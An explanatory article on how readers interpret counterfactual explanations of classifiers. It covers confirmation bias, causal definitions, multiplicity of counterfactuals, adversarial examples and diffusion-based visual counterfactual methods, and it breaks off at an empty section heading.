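# Confirmation bias and faulty conclusions in reading counterfactual explanations of classifiers

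## What are counterfactual explanations, and how could confirmation bias affect their readers?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "grant" and "refuse" or photographs of birds into species. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. For a new input, the program computes a number for each class, called the class score, and picks the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score and a cut-off do the same job. A neural network computes its scores using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a person who read them all would still not know why the network refused one application and granted another.

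A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that the classifier decides differently. It explains the original decision by showing what would have altered it, without referring to the classifier's weights. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) describes such explanations as the minimum changes in feature values that flip a model's prediction to a more desirable one. A feature is one recorded property of the input, such as an applicant's income. Desirability matters to someone who wants a loan, but in research on images the new class, usually called the target class, need only be different.

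### The nearest input with a different decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) defined counterfactual explanations precisely in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted an explanation that a company could give a customer without disclosing how its system works. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to somebody with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that the lender would have granted it if their income had been £45,000. In general form, the explanation is that the classifier returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had other values and all the others had stayed the same.

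Many statements of this kind can be true of one decision. If £45,000 is enough, £60,000 presumably is too. Wachter and colleagues therefore ask for the closest changed input, the one that alters as little as possible, and they find it by turning the usual training procedure round. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for the x′ that minimises

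λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, f(x′) is the classifier's score for the changed one, y′ is the score wanted, and d is a measure of distance. The left-hand term penalises missing the wanted score and the right-hand term penalises straying from the original. The number λ sets the balance between them: the search solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the score comes close enough to y′.

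The explanation the search returns depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a sensible first choice, dividing the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. Suppose applicants' incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median and their years in a job typically lie four years from it. A raise of £15,000 is then a distance of 1.5, while a raise of £10,000 together with four more years in the job is a distance of 2. If both would secure the loan, the search picks the raise alone. This measure tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short.

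A different distance measure can give a different explanation of the same decision. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what changes would have brought each student's prediction to the average. For one student, with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, a plain squared distance lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score, to 38.4. The weighted distance left the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34. Somebody who saw only one of these explanations might well think that the network relied mostly on grades, or mostly on the exam. Neither explanation supports that conclusion, although both are correct.

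### From a loan to a photograph

The features of an image are pixels rather than named quantities such as income, and people can't make sense of a list of altered pixels. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that computer scientists already knew the same search, when run on images, as adversarial perturbation. It finds a change that people can barely see but that moves the image into an entirely different class. The altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them.

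Later methods deal with this by making the edits with a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic images. The result, called a visual counterfactual, is an edited picture that still looks like a photograph and that the classifier assigns to the target class. Even a realistic counterfactual can be very hard to interpret. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that a classifier correctly recognises. A recent method edits the photograph until the classifier labels it a bulbul, another kind of bird. The new picture is realistic and close to the original, but the method has changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption.

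The picture shows that the four changes are jointly sufficient, meaning that together they flip the decision to bulbul, but not which of them were responsible. Four changes can be combined in fifteen ways, counting each one alone, and the method has tried only one of these. The head alone might have been enough, or the head and feathers together. The caption could also have mattered, absurd as that sounds. If bulbul photographs in the training data carried a certain style of caption, a classifier could have learned to use it. Such a caption would be a spurious feature, one that predicts the class in the training data without defining it.

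Sobieski and colleagues call an edit entangled if it changes several properties together, so that nobody can tell their effects apart, and dispersed if it spreads its changes over many parts of the image. The jay edit is both, but an edit can be just one. Changing the shape and colour of only the bird's head would be entangled without being dispersed, while slightly warming the colours across the whole photograph would be a dispersed edit that changes a single property. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues note in *V-CECE* that the literature on counterfactual images frequently reports dispersed edits, so the jay is not peculiar to one method.

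The picture does not settle the question, so a reader who wants an answer has to supply part of it. Psychologists have studied for decades how people supply what is missing.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and learned after every set whether it fitted. Wason told the students to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. After a wrong announcement, they continued until they found the rule, gave up or had spent more than 45 minutes.

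One of them, a 19-year-old first-year student, began with 8, 10, 12, explaining that two is added each time. This fitted the rule, and so did her next three tries, 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. She announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time, which was wrong. She then tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, which both fitted, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. That was also wrong. She announced two more wrong rules, each a rewording of the idea that the numbers rise by equal steps. Then she tried 1, 4, 9, and after 17 minutes she found the correct rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order.

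Her first four sets could not have shown that her rule was wrong. Numbers that go up by two also go up, so every set she made from her rule was certain to fit the true one, however many she tried. She needed a set that broke her rule but that the experimenter would accept, such as 2, 4, 7. A refusal would not have helped. The experimenter would have rejected 6, 4, 2, for example, but that set also breaks "add two each time", so the result would have been consistent with her rule.

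Six of the 29 students gave the right rule at their first announcement, 13 announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The six tested an average of 8 sets before their first announcement, compared with 3.7 for the students whose first announcement was wrong. The six also tested far more sets that conflicted with the reasons they had been giving. Wason called what misled the rest "confirming evidence", and he thought the experiment showed the danger of relying on it alone.

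The students may not have been biased. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that they were following a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis on cases where you expect the property to be present. This strategy fails in the 2-4-6 task because Wason chose a true rule much broader than the rules that occur to people. If the true rule had been narrower, such as consecutive even numbers, the student with "add two each time" would have found her mistake by a positive test, since 1, 3, 5 fits her rule and the experimenter would have rejected it. Tests outside her rule would have been useless in that case.

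Klayman and Ha also show that positive tests are often the better choice. Suppose that 10 patients in 100 have a disease, and that a doctor's rule picks out 10 patients and is right about six of them. Checking a patient the rule picks out reveals an error four times in 10, while checking a patient it passes over reveals one only four times in 90. In general, positive tests are more likely to find a counterexample when the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the thing it is meant to predict, and that thing is present in fewer than half of all cases. Positive testing is therefore a sensible habit that fails in certain conditions, and preferring it does not show that someone is protecting a belief.

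Nickerson's (1998) review, *Confirmation Bias*, defines the term broadly, as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. He uses the term for something people do unwittingly, unlike a barrister deliberately building a case for a client. The bias can be motivated by a wish to keep a belief, but it also occurs when people have no stake in the answer, as in Wason's number task.

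Bias in interpreting evidence matters more here than bias in choosing what to test, because someone who reads a finished counterfactual usually hasn't chosen a test. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross (1983) in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The researchers had led one group to believe that the child came from a well-off background and the other that she came from a poor one. The first group judged her ability to be above her grade level, and the second judged it to be below.

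Nickerson also explains that an observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. An observation that is equally probable under both is not diagnostic and should not change a belief. People often consider only how well an observation fits the hypothesis they have in mind. In experiments with coloured beads drawn from a bag, some people grew more confident after a draw that was equally likely under both hypotheses.

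The jay fits this description closely. An edit that changes the feathers and everything else should change the decision to bulbul whether the classifier relies on the feathers or the head. The flip is therefore no evidence for one over the other, although a reader who expected feathers can easily feel that the picture has confirmed this. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because in each of them the feathers change along with the rest and the decision flips. The reader's favoured explanation passes again, as the student's did with 14, 16, 18 and 20, 22, 24.

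### Three errors, one of them confirmation bias

Readers of counterfactuals can go wrong in at least three ways, which call for different evidence and probably for different cures.

Readers can mistake an incidental change, one that the new decision does not depend on, for a cause. If the classifier responds only to the jay's head, the new feathers are incidental, and a reader who thinks they changed the decision is over-reading the picture, or concluding more about causes than it supports. A reader can do this without any prior belief. Somebody who has never heard of a bulbul may just notice the largest or brightest change. Spanos and colleagues give the example of an image generator that adds a blob resembling a bus to a street scene. The viewer concludes that the bus changed the decision, but the classifier may have reacted to a shift in the pixels without detecting a bus.

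Readers can also favour a cause they already believed in, which is confirmation bias in the strict sense. Suppose one reader expects classifiers to look at plumage and another suspects that they rely on captions instead. Both see the edited jay, and each becomes more confident in his own view. One of them may be right, but he didn't learn it from the picture. Since readers with this bias draw different conclusions from the same evidence depending on their prior beliefs, an experimenter must know or control those beliefs to detect it.

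Finally, readers who understand the classifier correctly can still mistake its pattern for a fact about the world. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes only the beliefs of the decision-maker, human or machine, "which need not reflect reality". They mention somebody who trusts a person because she is a Capricorn. It may be true that he would not have trusted her had she been born in August, but this tells us nothing about Capricorns. The mistake is harder to notice in medicine. Another of their networks scored the diabetes risk of women of Pima heritage, and according to one explanation, a woman's score would be 0.51 if her serum insulin level were 154.3. This describes the network's output. It does not show whether changing her insulin would change her risk of diabetes, because the method uses no causal model and treats the variables as independent of one another.

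Sobieski and colleagues combine two different claims. They argue that image counterfactuals without a region constraint, a rule that only a chosen part of the picture may change, prevent explicit conclusions and "may even lead to faulty reasoning due to phenomenons like confirmation bias". The first claim is a matter of logic, and the jay example is enough to establish it because, as Sobieski and colleagues note, nobody can be certain that the seemingly irrelevant changes had no influence. The second is a prediction about people, and it is plausible given what Nickerson reviews. But the paper's main experiments don't measure what readers conclude. They measure how realistic the edited images are, how close they are to the originals, how sparse their changes are, and the flip rate, which is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Even if readers did name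 the wrong cause for the bulbul, that alone would not show confirmation bias, because people with no expectations about birds or classifiers could make the same mistake.

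## What can a reader validly conclude from a counterfactual?

A reader who sees one counterfactual can conclude that its changes are together enough to flip the classifier's prediction, but not that any one of them was necessary or would have been enough alone.

Even the valid conclusion applies only to the input being explained. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows that nearly all existing methods look for changes that flip one decision, with no guarantee that the same changes would flip another decision of the same kind. In the paper's example, a program chooses an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema and a friend who likes skiing to the mountains, so changing the favourite activity from reading to skiing flips the decision. On a mild day, it sends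 both friends to the cinema, so the same change has no effect.

### A jay with four changes

In an invented version of the jay example, a classifier gives every photograph a bulbul score and answers "bulbul" at 3 or more and "jay" below that. The original photograph scores 0. The edit gives the bird a bulbul's feathers, which add 2 points, and a bulbul's head, which adds 1. It also changes the branch, which adds 2, and the caption, which adds nothing. The edited photograph scores 5, so the answer becomes "bulbul". The reader sees both photographs and both answers, but not the score or how much each change added to it.

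A set of changes is sufficient if making only those changes flips the decision. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A change is necessary to the edit if undoing only that change undoes the flip.

No single change to the jay is sufficient to flip the decision, since the largest adds only 2 of the 3 points needed. No single change is necessary either, because the score is still 3 without the new feathers, 4 without the new head, 3 without the new branch and 5 without the new caption. Any two of the feathers, head and branch add at least 3 points, so there are three minimal sets. Of the 15 possible sets of changes, 8 flip the decision: the three pairs, the three changes together, and each of those four with the caption added. The head adds half as many points as the feathers but matters just as much to the decision, because either can complete a pair.

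A reader who expected feathers to matter sees that the feathers and the classifier's answer have both changed, and takes this as confirmation. But if the jay's original feathers were restored and everything else stayed changed, the classifier would still answer "bulbul". This reader is still right that feathers add points. A reader who suspected the caption would find equal support in the same picture, but would be entirely wrong.

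The picture is also compatible with different classifiers. The two photographs would still get the same two answers if the cut-off were 5 or 2. At 5, the feathers, head and branch would each be necessary. At 2, either the feathers or the branch alone would be sufficient.

### Did the feathers cause the new answer?

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, no single change caused the answer "bulbul", because the classifier would still give that answer if any one change were undone. That seems wrong, since the changes together did make the difference.

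The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 that covers outcomes with more than one sufficient cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares it with a stricter version, using the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough. Under the original definition, we may imagine that the arsonist never dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. The stricter version lets us hold other things fixed only at their actual values, so the lightning and the match together are a cause, and each is only part of one.

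Both versions also require a cause to be minimal. Halpern notes that without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

Under the original definition, the jay's new feathers are a cause of the new answer, because if the old branch is put back, the score is 3 with the new feathers and 1 without them. The new head and the new branch are causes for similar reasons. Under the stricter definition, the causes are the three pairs of these changes, since undoing any two lowers the score to 2 or less. The caption, like the sneeze, is not even part of a cause under either definition. *Causes and Explanations* (2013), which sets out the original definition, mentions Pearl's term "contributory cause" for something that makes a difference only once other things have been altered, which fits the feathers well. A reader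 can therefore reasonably say that the feathers contributed, but would be wrong under either definition to say that the feathers rather than the head changed the decision.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, apply this account to classifiers. They describe a feature's original value, rather than the change to it, as necessary or sufficient. If changing a feature is sufficient to flip the decision, its original value was necessary for the original decision. An ideal explanation would name values that were both necessary and sufficient. They point out that such explanations are rare, so they measure each property as the share of situations in which it holds.

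*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes a simple way to do this with probabilities. The sufficiency of x for y is the probability of y given x, and its necessity is the probability of x given y. The four changes to the jay photograph can be combined in 16 ways, including making none of them. If all 16 are equally likely, the classifier answers "bulbul" for 6 of the 8 photographs with new feathers, and 6 of the 8 photographs that it labels "bulbul" have new feathers. The feathers therefore score 75% on both measures, as do the head and the branch. The caption scores 50%, the same as an irrelevant change would.

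Decisions that can be flipped in several ways are common in real data too. Mothilal and colleagues took three datasets about incomes and loans and ranked the features with LIME and SHAP, two programs that score how much each feature contributed to a decision. They then searched for counterfactuals for 200 inputs, allowing only one highly ranked feature to change. In a dataset of German credit applications with 20 features, changing any one of the top three alone produced a valid counterfactual at most half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing only the features outside the top three almost always worked, as did changing everything except one top-ranked feature. The comparison is a little unfair, because a search has many more options with 17 features than with one, but it still means that a feature can contribute a lot to a decision without being necessary or sufficient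 for it.

### Which tests separate the candidates?

A reader who can request more edited pictures of the jay might undo each change in turn, then try each change alone. The reader could also test the changes in pairs.

| Change | Score with this change alone | Score with only this change undone | Pairs including it that flip the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 2 (jay) | 3 (bulbul) | 2 of 3 |
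| Head | 1 (jay) | 4 (bulbul) | 2 of 3 |
| Branch | 2 (jay) | 3 (bulbul) | 2 of 3 |
| Caption | 0 (jay) | 5 (bulbul) | 0 of 3 |

Undoing the changes one at a time gives "bulbul" all four times, and making them one at a time gives "jay" all four times. From these eight answers alone, a reader can't distinguish the effect of the feathers from that of the caption. Testing the changes in pairs reveals the difference, because changing the feathers along with either the head or the branch flips the decision, while combining the caption change with any other single change does not.

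A reader who believes that the flip needs new feathers can best test that belief with a picture that has a new head and a new branch but keeps the jay's own feathers. This picture scores 3, so the classifier outputs "bulbul", which refutes the belief. A reader who requests only pictures with new feathers will never see it. The sequence 2, 4, 7 would have been the same kind of test for Wason's student, because it breaks the student's rule and still gets a "yes".

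*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes a related pair of searches on images. One looks for the smallest region that is sufficient for a decision, and the other looks for the smallest region whose removal changes the decision. These regions can differ in size. For the edited jay, keeping two changes is enough to preserve the answer "bulbul", and removing two is enough to lose it. With a cut-off of 5, preserving the answer would require keeping three changes, and losing it would require removing only one.

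Seeing the scores would save a lot of work if the effects of changes always added up. The four single changes score 2, 1, 2 and 0, which add up to the 5 points of the full edit, so a reader could then calculate the score of any combination without testing it. But in a neural network, changes may strengthen or cancel one another. A bulbul's head, for example, might add a lot to the score above a bulbul's feathers and very little above a jay's. The reader therefore can't safely skip testing any combination.

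The number of possible tests then grows very quickly. With *n* changes, there are 2*n* tests that make or undo a single change, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of changes, and 2ⁿ − 1 sets of one or more changes. Ten changes give 20 single-change tests, 45 pairs and 1,023 sets, and 20 changes give 40, 190 and 1,048,575.

Better search methods may not remove this difficulty. Amgoud and Cooper studied classifiers that can be written as a logical formula over yes-or-no features. Checking whether a given set of changes flips the decision takes time proportional to the number of features. Finding such a set is NP-hard, and confirming that a given set is the smallest possible is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method for either task that works in every case. These are worst-case results, and some questions of this kind are easy for simpler classifiers such as decision trees.

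Researchers therefore take shortcuts. Spanos and colleagues plan a list of edits, make them one at a time and stop when the decision flips. They acknowledge that their full list may not be the only smallest one and that part of it might be enough. Stopping early shortens the list, but which edits end up in the explanation depends on their order. If the jay gets its new caption first, then the feathers, then the head, the decision flips at the head, and the useless caption stays in the explanation. If the jay gets the head first and then the feathers, the decision flips at the feathers, so the last edit looks decisive in each case only because of the order.

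### One decision has many counterfactuals

Asking for the closest counterfactual removes some incidental changes. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives an example of two altered versions of a loan application, both of which the classifier would accept. They are identical except that one also changes the applicant's gender from female to male, which the classifier ignores. An applicant who sees that version would think her gender had counted against her. The closest counterfactual would leave out the gender change, because dropping a change that has no effect on the decision always brings the altered application closer to the original.

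Similarly, the closest counterfactual for the jay would contain only two changes. Each would be necessary to that edit, so a reader could correctly say that the new answer in that picture depended on both, which is a stronger conclusion than joint sufficiency. But a flip doesn't always need these two changes, because two other pairs also work, and the distance measure determines which pair the reader sees. Freiesleben points out that several counterfactuals can be equally close, so there may not be a single closest one.

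One decision has many different counterfactuals, all of them correct, which is known as the problem of multiplicity. Sobieski and colleagues flipped the decision for their real jay by allowing changes only to the head, and also by allowing changes only to the body. They got a cat classified as a tiger by changing either its paws or its snout. Because these were new edits, they don't show what the head or the feathers contributed in the earlier picture with four changes.

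Counterfactuals for tabular data have the same problem. Mothilal and colleagues generated four counterfactuals per German credit application and counted how often each feature changed. They used DiCE, a method designed to make its counterfactuals differ from one another, and in 98% of cases the features it changed most were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of people the applicant had to support. The method of Wachter and colleagues, run several times from random starting points, mostly changed the credit amount. Both methods were applied to the same classifier, but readers who saw only DiCE's results would form a different idea of what it relied on than readers who saw only the other method's.

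Wachter and colleagues suggest that a diverse set of counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one. A reader who sees the jay become a bulbul when its feathers and head are changed, and again when the head and branch are changed, knows that the feathers don't have to change. But the same reader may conclude that the head must change because it changes in both pictures. This is false, because changing the feathers and branch is also enough. A set of counterfactuals can show that a change is unnecessary, but it can't show that a change is necessary unless it would include any counterfactual that works without that change.

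### Can one thing change while the rest stay the same?

A counterfactual explanation of a loan denial can give the income at which the classifier would have approved the applicant, with everything else unchanged. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a lender that uses both income and time in the current job. An applicant who changes jobs to raise her income also resets her time in the job, so she may reach the given income and still be denied. If she waits for a pay rise instead, both features improve, and a smaller rise may be enough. The explanation is correct about the classifier in both cases, but neither option changes income alone.

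Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions that people easily overlook when they rely on such explanations:

- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.
- The training data alone can put different features on a common scale. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might make it equivalent to $10,000.
- The features matter only to this decision. In fact, somebody who needs a new employer's health insurance has good reason to ignore advice to stay put.
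- The classifier stays the same over time, gives only a yes or a no, and never penalises going further in the recommended direction. A real one might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five.

Without these assumptions, a reader can still conclude that the classifier would have accepted the altered application, but not that an applicant who follows the advice will get the loan.

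Whether features can change independently also matters for images. Testing the jay's head alone means putting a bulbul's head on a jay's body, and no such bird exists. The classifier's answer is still a fact about the classifier, but it may reveal more about how the classifier handles unrealistic inputs than about how it tells ordinary jays from bulbuls. Mothilal and colleagues state that their definitions assume any feature can change without the others, and they leave features that affect each other to later work.

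### The classifier may react to something nobody can see

The worked example rests on the assumption that only the four changes a person would list could matter. But "new feathers" is a reader's name for thousands of altered pixels, and the classifier may be responding to something else in them. Suppose that the jay's new feathers, head and branch are worth 0 points, and that the edit also adds a faint pattern worth 5. The reader would see the same photographs and the same answers. Changing the feathers back might even reverse the decision, because repainting that area would erase part of the pattern, and the feathers would then look necessary.

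Adversarial examples, images altered almost invisibly so that a classifier gets them wrong, show that classifiers can react in this way. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that searching for an adversarial example is formally the same as searching for a counterfactual, since both look for the closest input that the classifier puts in a different class. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for the two searches are equivalent, and derive upper limits on how much their results can differ.

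Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial examples do not explain anything because they make tiny changes to too many variables and are not possible real images. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers found that changing one clearly visible pixel can make a network misclassify most images, yet nobody learns anything from that pixel. Adversarial images also still work when printed and photographed, so they can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift think counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples because the features they change mean something to people. An applicant understands "income", but the redness of one pixel does not explain why a picture shows a building.

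Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different. A classifier that was always right would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really was a 9, but no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must be misclassified. This is a good definition, but a reader who relies on it can still misread a counterfactual. If an edit turns the jay into a convincing bulbul, "bulbul" is the right answer and the picture is not adversarial in Freiesleben's sense, but the classifier may still have given that answer because of a faint pattern.

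Many researchers hope that realistic edits reduce this risk, and Freiesleben's explanation of why the search so often finds adversarial images gives that hope some support. Training photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. A classifier is fairly reliable near them and much less so elsewhere, so the nearest image that it classifies differently will probably lie in the unreliable part. Keeping edits realistic should rule out many of these images, including those that are obviously noise.

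Requiring a counterfactual to look realistic does not rule out all adversarial examples. Freiesleben argues that the dangerous ones are realistic images of a kind the classifier has not seen. Researchers also disagree about why adversarial examples exist. On one account that Freiesleben describes, they work through patterns that predict the class in the training data but that people don't use. If that is right, a generative model trained on real photographs could well reproduce those patterns, so greater realism would not remove them. Freiesleben treats it as an open empirical question whether a better measure of distance would produce fewer adversarial examples.

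A reader with access to the editing tool can partly test whether the classifier responds to the visible change. Repainting the jay's feathers as jay feathers with the same tool should not change the classification. If it changes to "bulbul", the classifier is reacting to traces of the tool. If the classifier responds to how bulbul feathers look, painting them afresh several times should change the classification to "bulbul" each time. Passing both tests would make the visible explanation more likely but would not prove it, because a pattern that survives being printed and photographed with a cheap camera might also survive repainting.

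## Why do image counterfactuals change so many things at once?

The edit that turned the jay into a bulbul also altered a branch and a copyright caption, which have nothing to do with either species. Most recent methods make such edits with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The unwanted changes come partly from how these models work and partly from the training data, the classifier and the penalties meant to keep edits small.

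### How a diffusion model makes an image

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to every pixel of a photograph and train a neural network to predict that noise from the result. They repeat this at many noise levels, up to one at which nothing of the photograph remains. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, give the standard formula for the noisy picture, which in simplified notation is

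x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where x₀ is the photograph, ε is the noise, and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. Suppose a is 0.64 and a pixel of brightness 0.5 receives noise of 1. Its noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, working backwards gives an estimated brightness of (1 − 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.575, which is fairly close to the truth.

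To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it, often for hundreds of steps. The overall structure of objects appears first and the small details last.

The result is a plausible photograph of something, and getting a bulbul takes guidance from a classifier. Bayes' theorem splits the direction in which the program should move the noisy picture into two parts:

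∇ log p(x_t | bulbul) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(bulbul | x_t)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel value, giving how fast a quantity rises as that value increases. The first part comes from the diffusion model and makes the picture more like a photograph, while the second comes from a classifier and makes it more like a bulbul. The classifier's part is multiplied by a number called the guidance scale, and a larger scale gives it more influence. Ordinary guidance uses a helper classifier trained on noisy images. Counterfactual methods use the classifier being explained instead.

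### One guided step

A counterfactual should resemble the original, so the program usually adds noise to the jay photograph only up to an intermediate level, then removes it step by step. At each step, it first estimates the finished picture, as in the pixel example. It feeds this estimate to the classifier and calculates the gradient, which is how strongly the log-probability of "bulbul" would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Then it removes some of the noise and adds to each pixel value its gradient times a small multiplier, which moves the picture towards "bulbul". If the gradient for one pixel is 0.2 and the multiplier is 0.1, the pixel ends up 0.02 brighter than denoising alone would have left it.

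This step acts on the whole image, not only the bird. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and a neural network's output usually depends at least slightly on nearly all of them, so the pull towards "bulbul" also affects the branch and the caption. The added noise also erases small details throughout the photograph, and the program has to redraw them. Lettering is such a detail, so the jay's caption may have changed without any pull from the classifier.

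### The early diffusion methods and their successors

The main difficulty for the early methods was that an ordinary classifier has learned only from clean images and gives poor guidance on noisy ones. DiME (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) completes the denoising at every step to give the classifier a clean image. DVCE, introduced in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022), corrects the gradient with a second classifier that is robust to adversarial examples, and penalises distance from the original image.

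ACE, which the researchers behind DiME published in 2023, starts from an adversarial attack. It passes the attacked image through noising and denoising, which filters out patterns that don't belong in a photograph. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that ACE adds fresh noise to the current picture at every iteration, while DiME and DVCE add it only once, at the start. ACE finishes by restoring the original pixels in regions that the edit barely changed. Latent-diffusion methods, such as the one by Farid and colleagues (2023), work on a compressed encoding of the picture, which a decoder then turns back into pixels.

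Newer methods take different approaches from these four. Sobieski and colleagues introduced their region constraint in 2025. *CounterFlow* (2026) trains a model to carry an image from its original class to the target class, using pairs of images with similar encodings. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) guides the diffusion with a network that predicts named concepts, and *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* edits a picture's objects separately. According to this last paper, existing approaches still often produce entangled changes, so the problem is not limited to the four older methods.

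### Attributes that go together in the training data

When ACE edited young faces to look old, it gave some of the women dark patches on their chins. Qiao and colleagues trace these patches to a correlation in the training photographs, where older men are more likely than younger men to have beards.

Either network could have learned this correlation. If the classifier learned it, the patch is a clue to how the classifier decides. If only the diffusion model learned it, the patch is just a side effect of adding the wrinkles. The edited face looks the same in both cases, so a reader would have to remove the patch and run the classifier again to tell which is true.

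Qiao and colleagues reduce such changes by penalising edits to features that a separate network has labelled spurious. When they strengthened the penalty on a task about smiling, the flip rate fell steadily, and they conclude that spurious features had driven many of the earlier flips. This is plausible, though almost any extra restriction would make flips harder. If they are right, the classifier really does use those features, and readers won't learn this from edits that leave them alone. The method then gives a better picture of what distinguishes smiling people than of what the classifier responds to. Bender and colleagues argue that correctly revealing the features a classifier uses matters more than image quality.

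An edit can change several attributes besides the intended one. Qiao and colleagues report a score called correlation difference, which they describe as the average number of other attributes that an edit alters by accident. For edits of age on a set of celebrity portraits, the score was 4.00 for DiME, 5.73 for ACE and 5.33 for their own method, which was designed to leave unrelated attributes alone.

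### A generative model that has seen other pictures

Several latent-diffusion methods use Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about 5 billion images. The classifiers they help to explain were often trained on about 1 million, the size of the standard ImageNet dataset. Sobieski and colleagues argue that such a generator can flip a classifier's decision by adding attributes that were absent from the classifier's training data. The new decision may then reveal little about how the classifier treats ordinary photographs, as can happen when an image shows a bulbul's head on a jay's body.

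The bus-like blob in Spanos and colleagues' example also comes from Stable Diffusion, but the two groups disagree about which generator to use. Sobieski and colleagues use one trained on the same data as the classifier. Spanos and colleagues avoid this because such a generator would learn the data's statistical biases and produce artificially favourable counterfactuals. Both objections seem right, because a generator trained on the classifier's data can learn the same association between beards and age, while one trained on other data can add a bus-like shape. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) avoids the choice by not generating images, partly because rendering introduces biases.

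### Noisy gradients

Guidance works badly when the classifier has to classify half-finished pictures. Sobieski and colleagues show this by editing a picture of a zebra so that a classifier would label it a sorrel, a reddish-brown horse. When they used the ordinary classifier unmodified, the edited area looked unrealistic and showed little sign of a horse. Giving the classifier an estimate of the finished picture produced something like a sorrel with parts missing. The size of the gradient still varied erratically from step to step, and averaging the gradient over successive steps filled in the missing parts. An erratic gradient leaves stray changes because it pushes pixels in directions that have little to do with horses.

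Even a clean, realistic image can be adversarial, which Bender and colleagues attribute to small local irregularities in the classifier's output. They therefore train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow its gradient to edit the image, then check whether the original classifier's prediction flips. This should give clearer edits, but the copy also affects which changes the reader sees, as does the robust second classifier in DVCE.

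### Penalties that permit many small changes

Most methods penalise the distance between the edited image and the original, but an edit can change many pixels and still have a small distance. Changing 200 pixel values by 0.5 each gives a total change of 100, and so does changing 10,000 values by 0.01 each. Both edits get the same penalty if it is based on the total change, but if it is based on the sum of the squared changes, the edit to 10,000 values gets a penalty of 1 and the edit to 200 values gets 50.

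Bender and colleagues describe a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". A clear change to the mouth would be easy to understand, but the smallest change with the same effect might be "a faint combination of unrelated pixels". Qiao and colleagues add that penalties on the total change apply to the whole picture and still allow local colour shifts and distorted shapes.

A strict limit on the number of changed pixels would rule out simple edits to the whole picture, such as a change in the lighting.

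### What the quality scores measure

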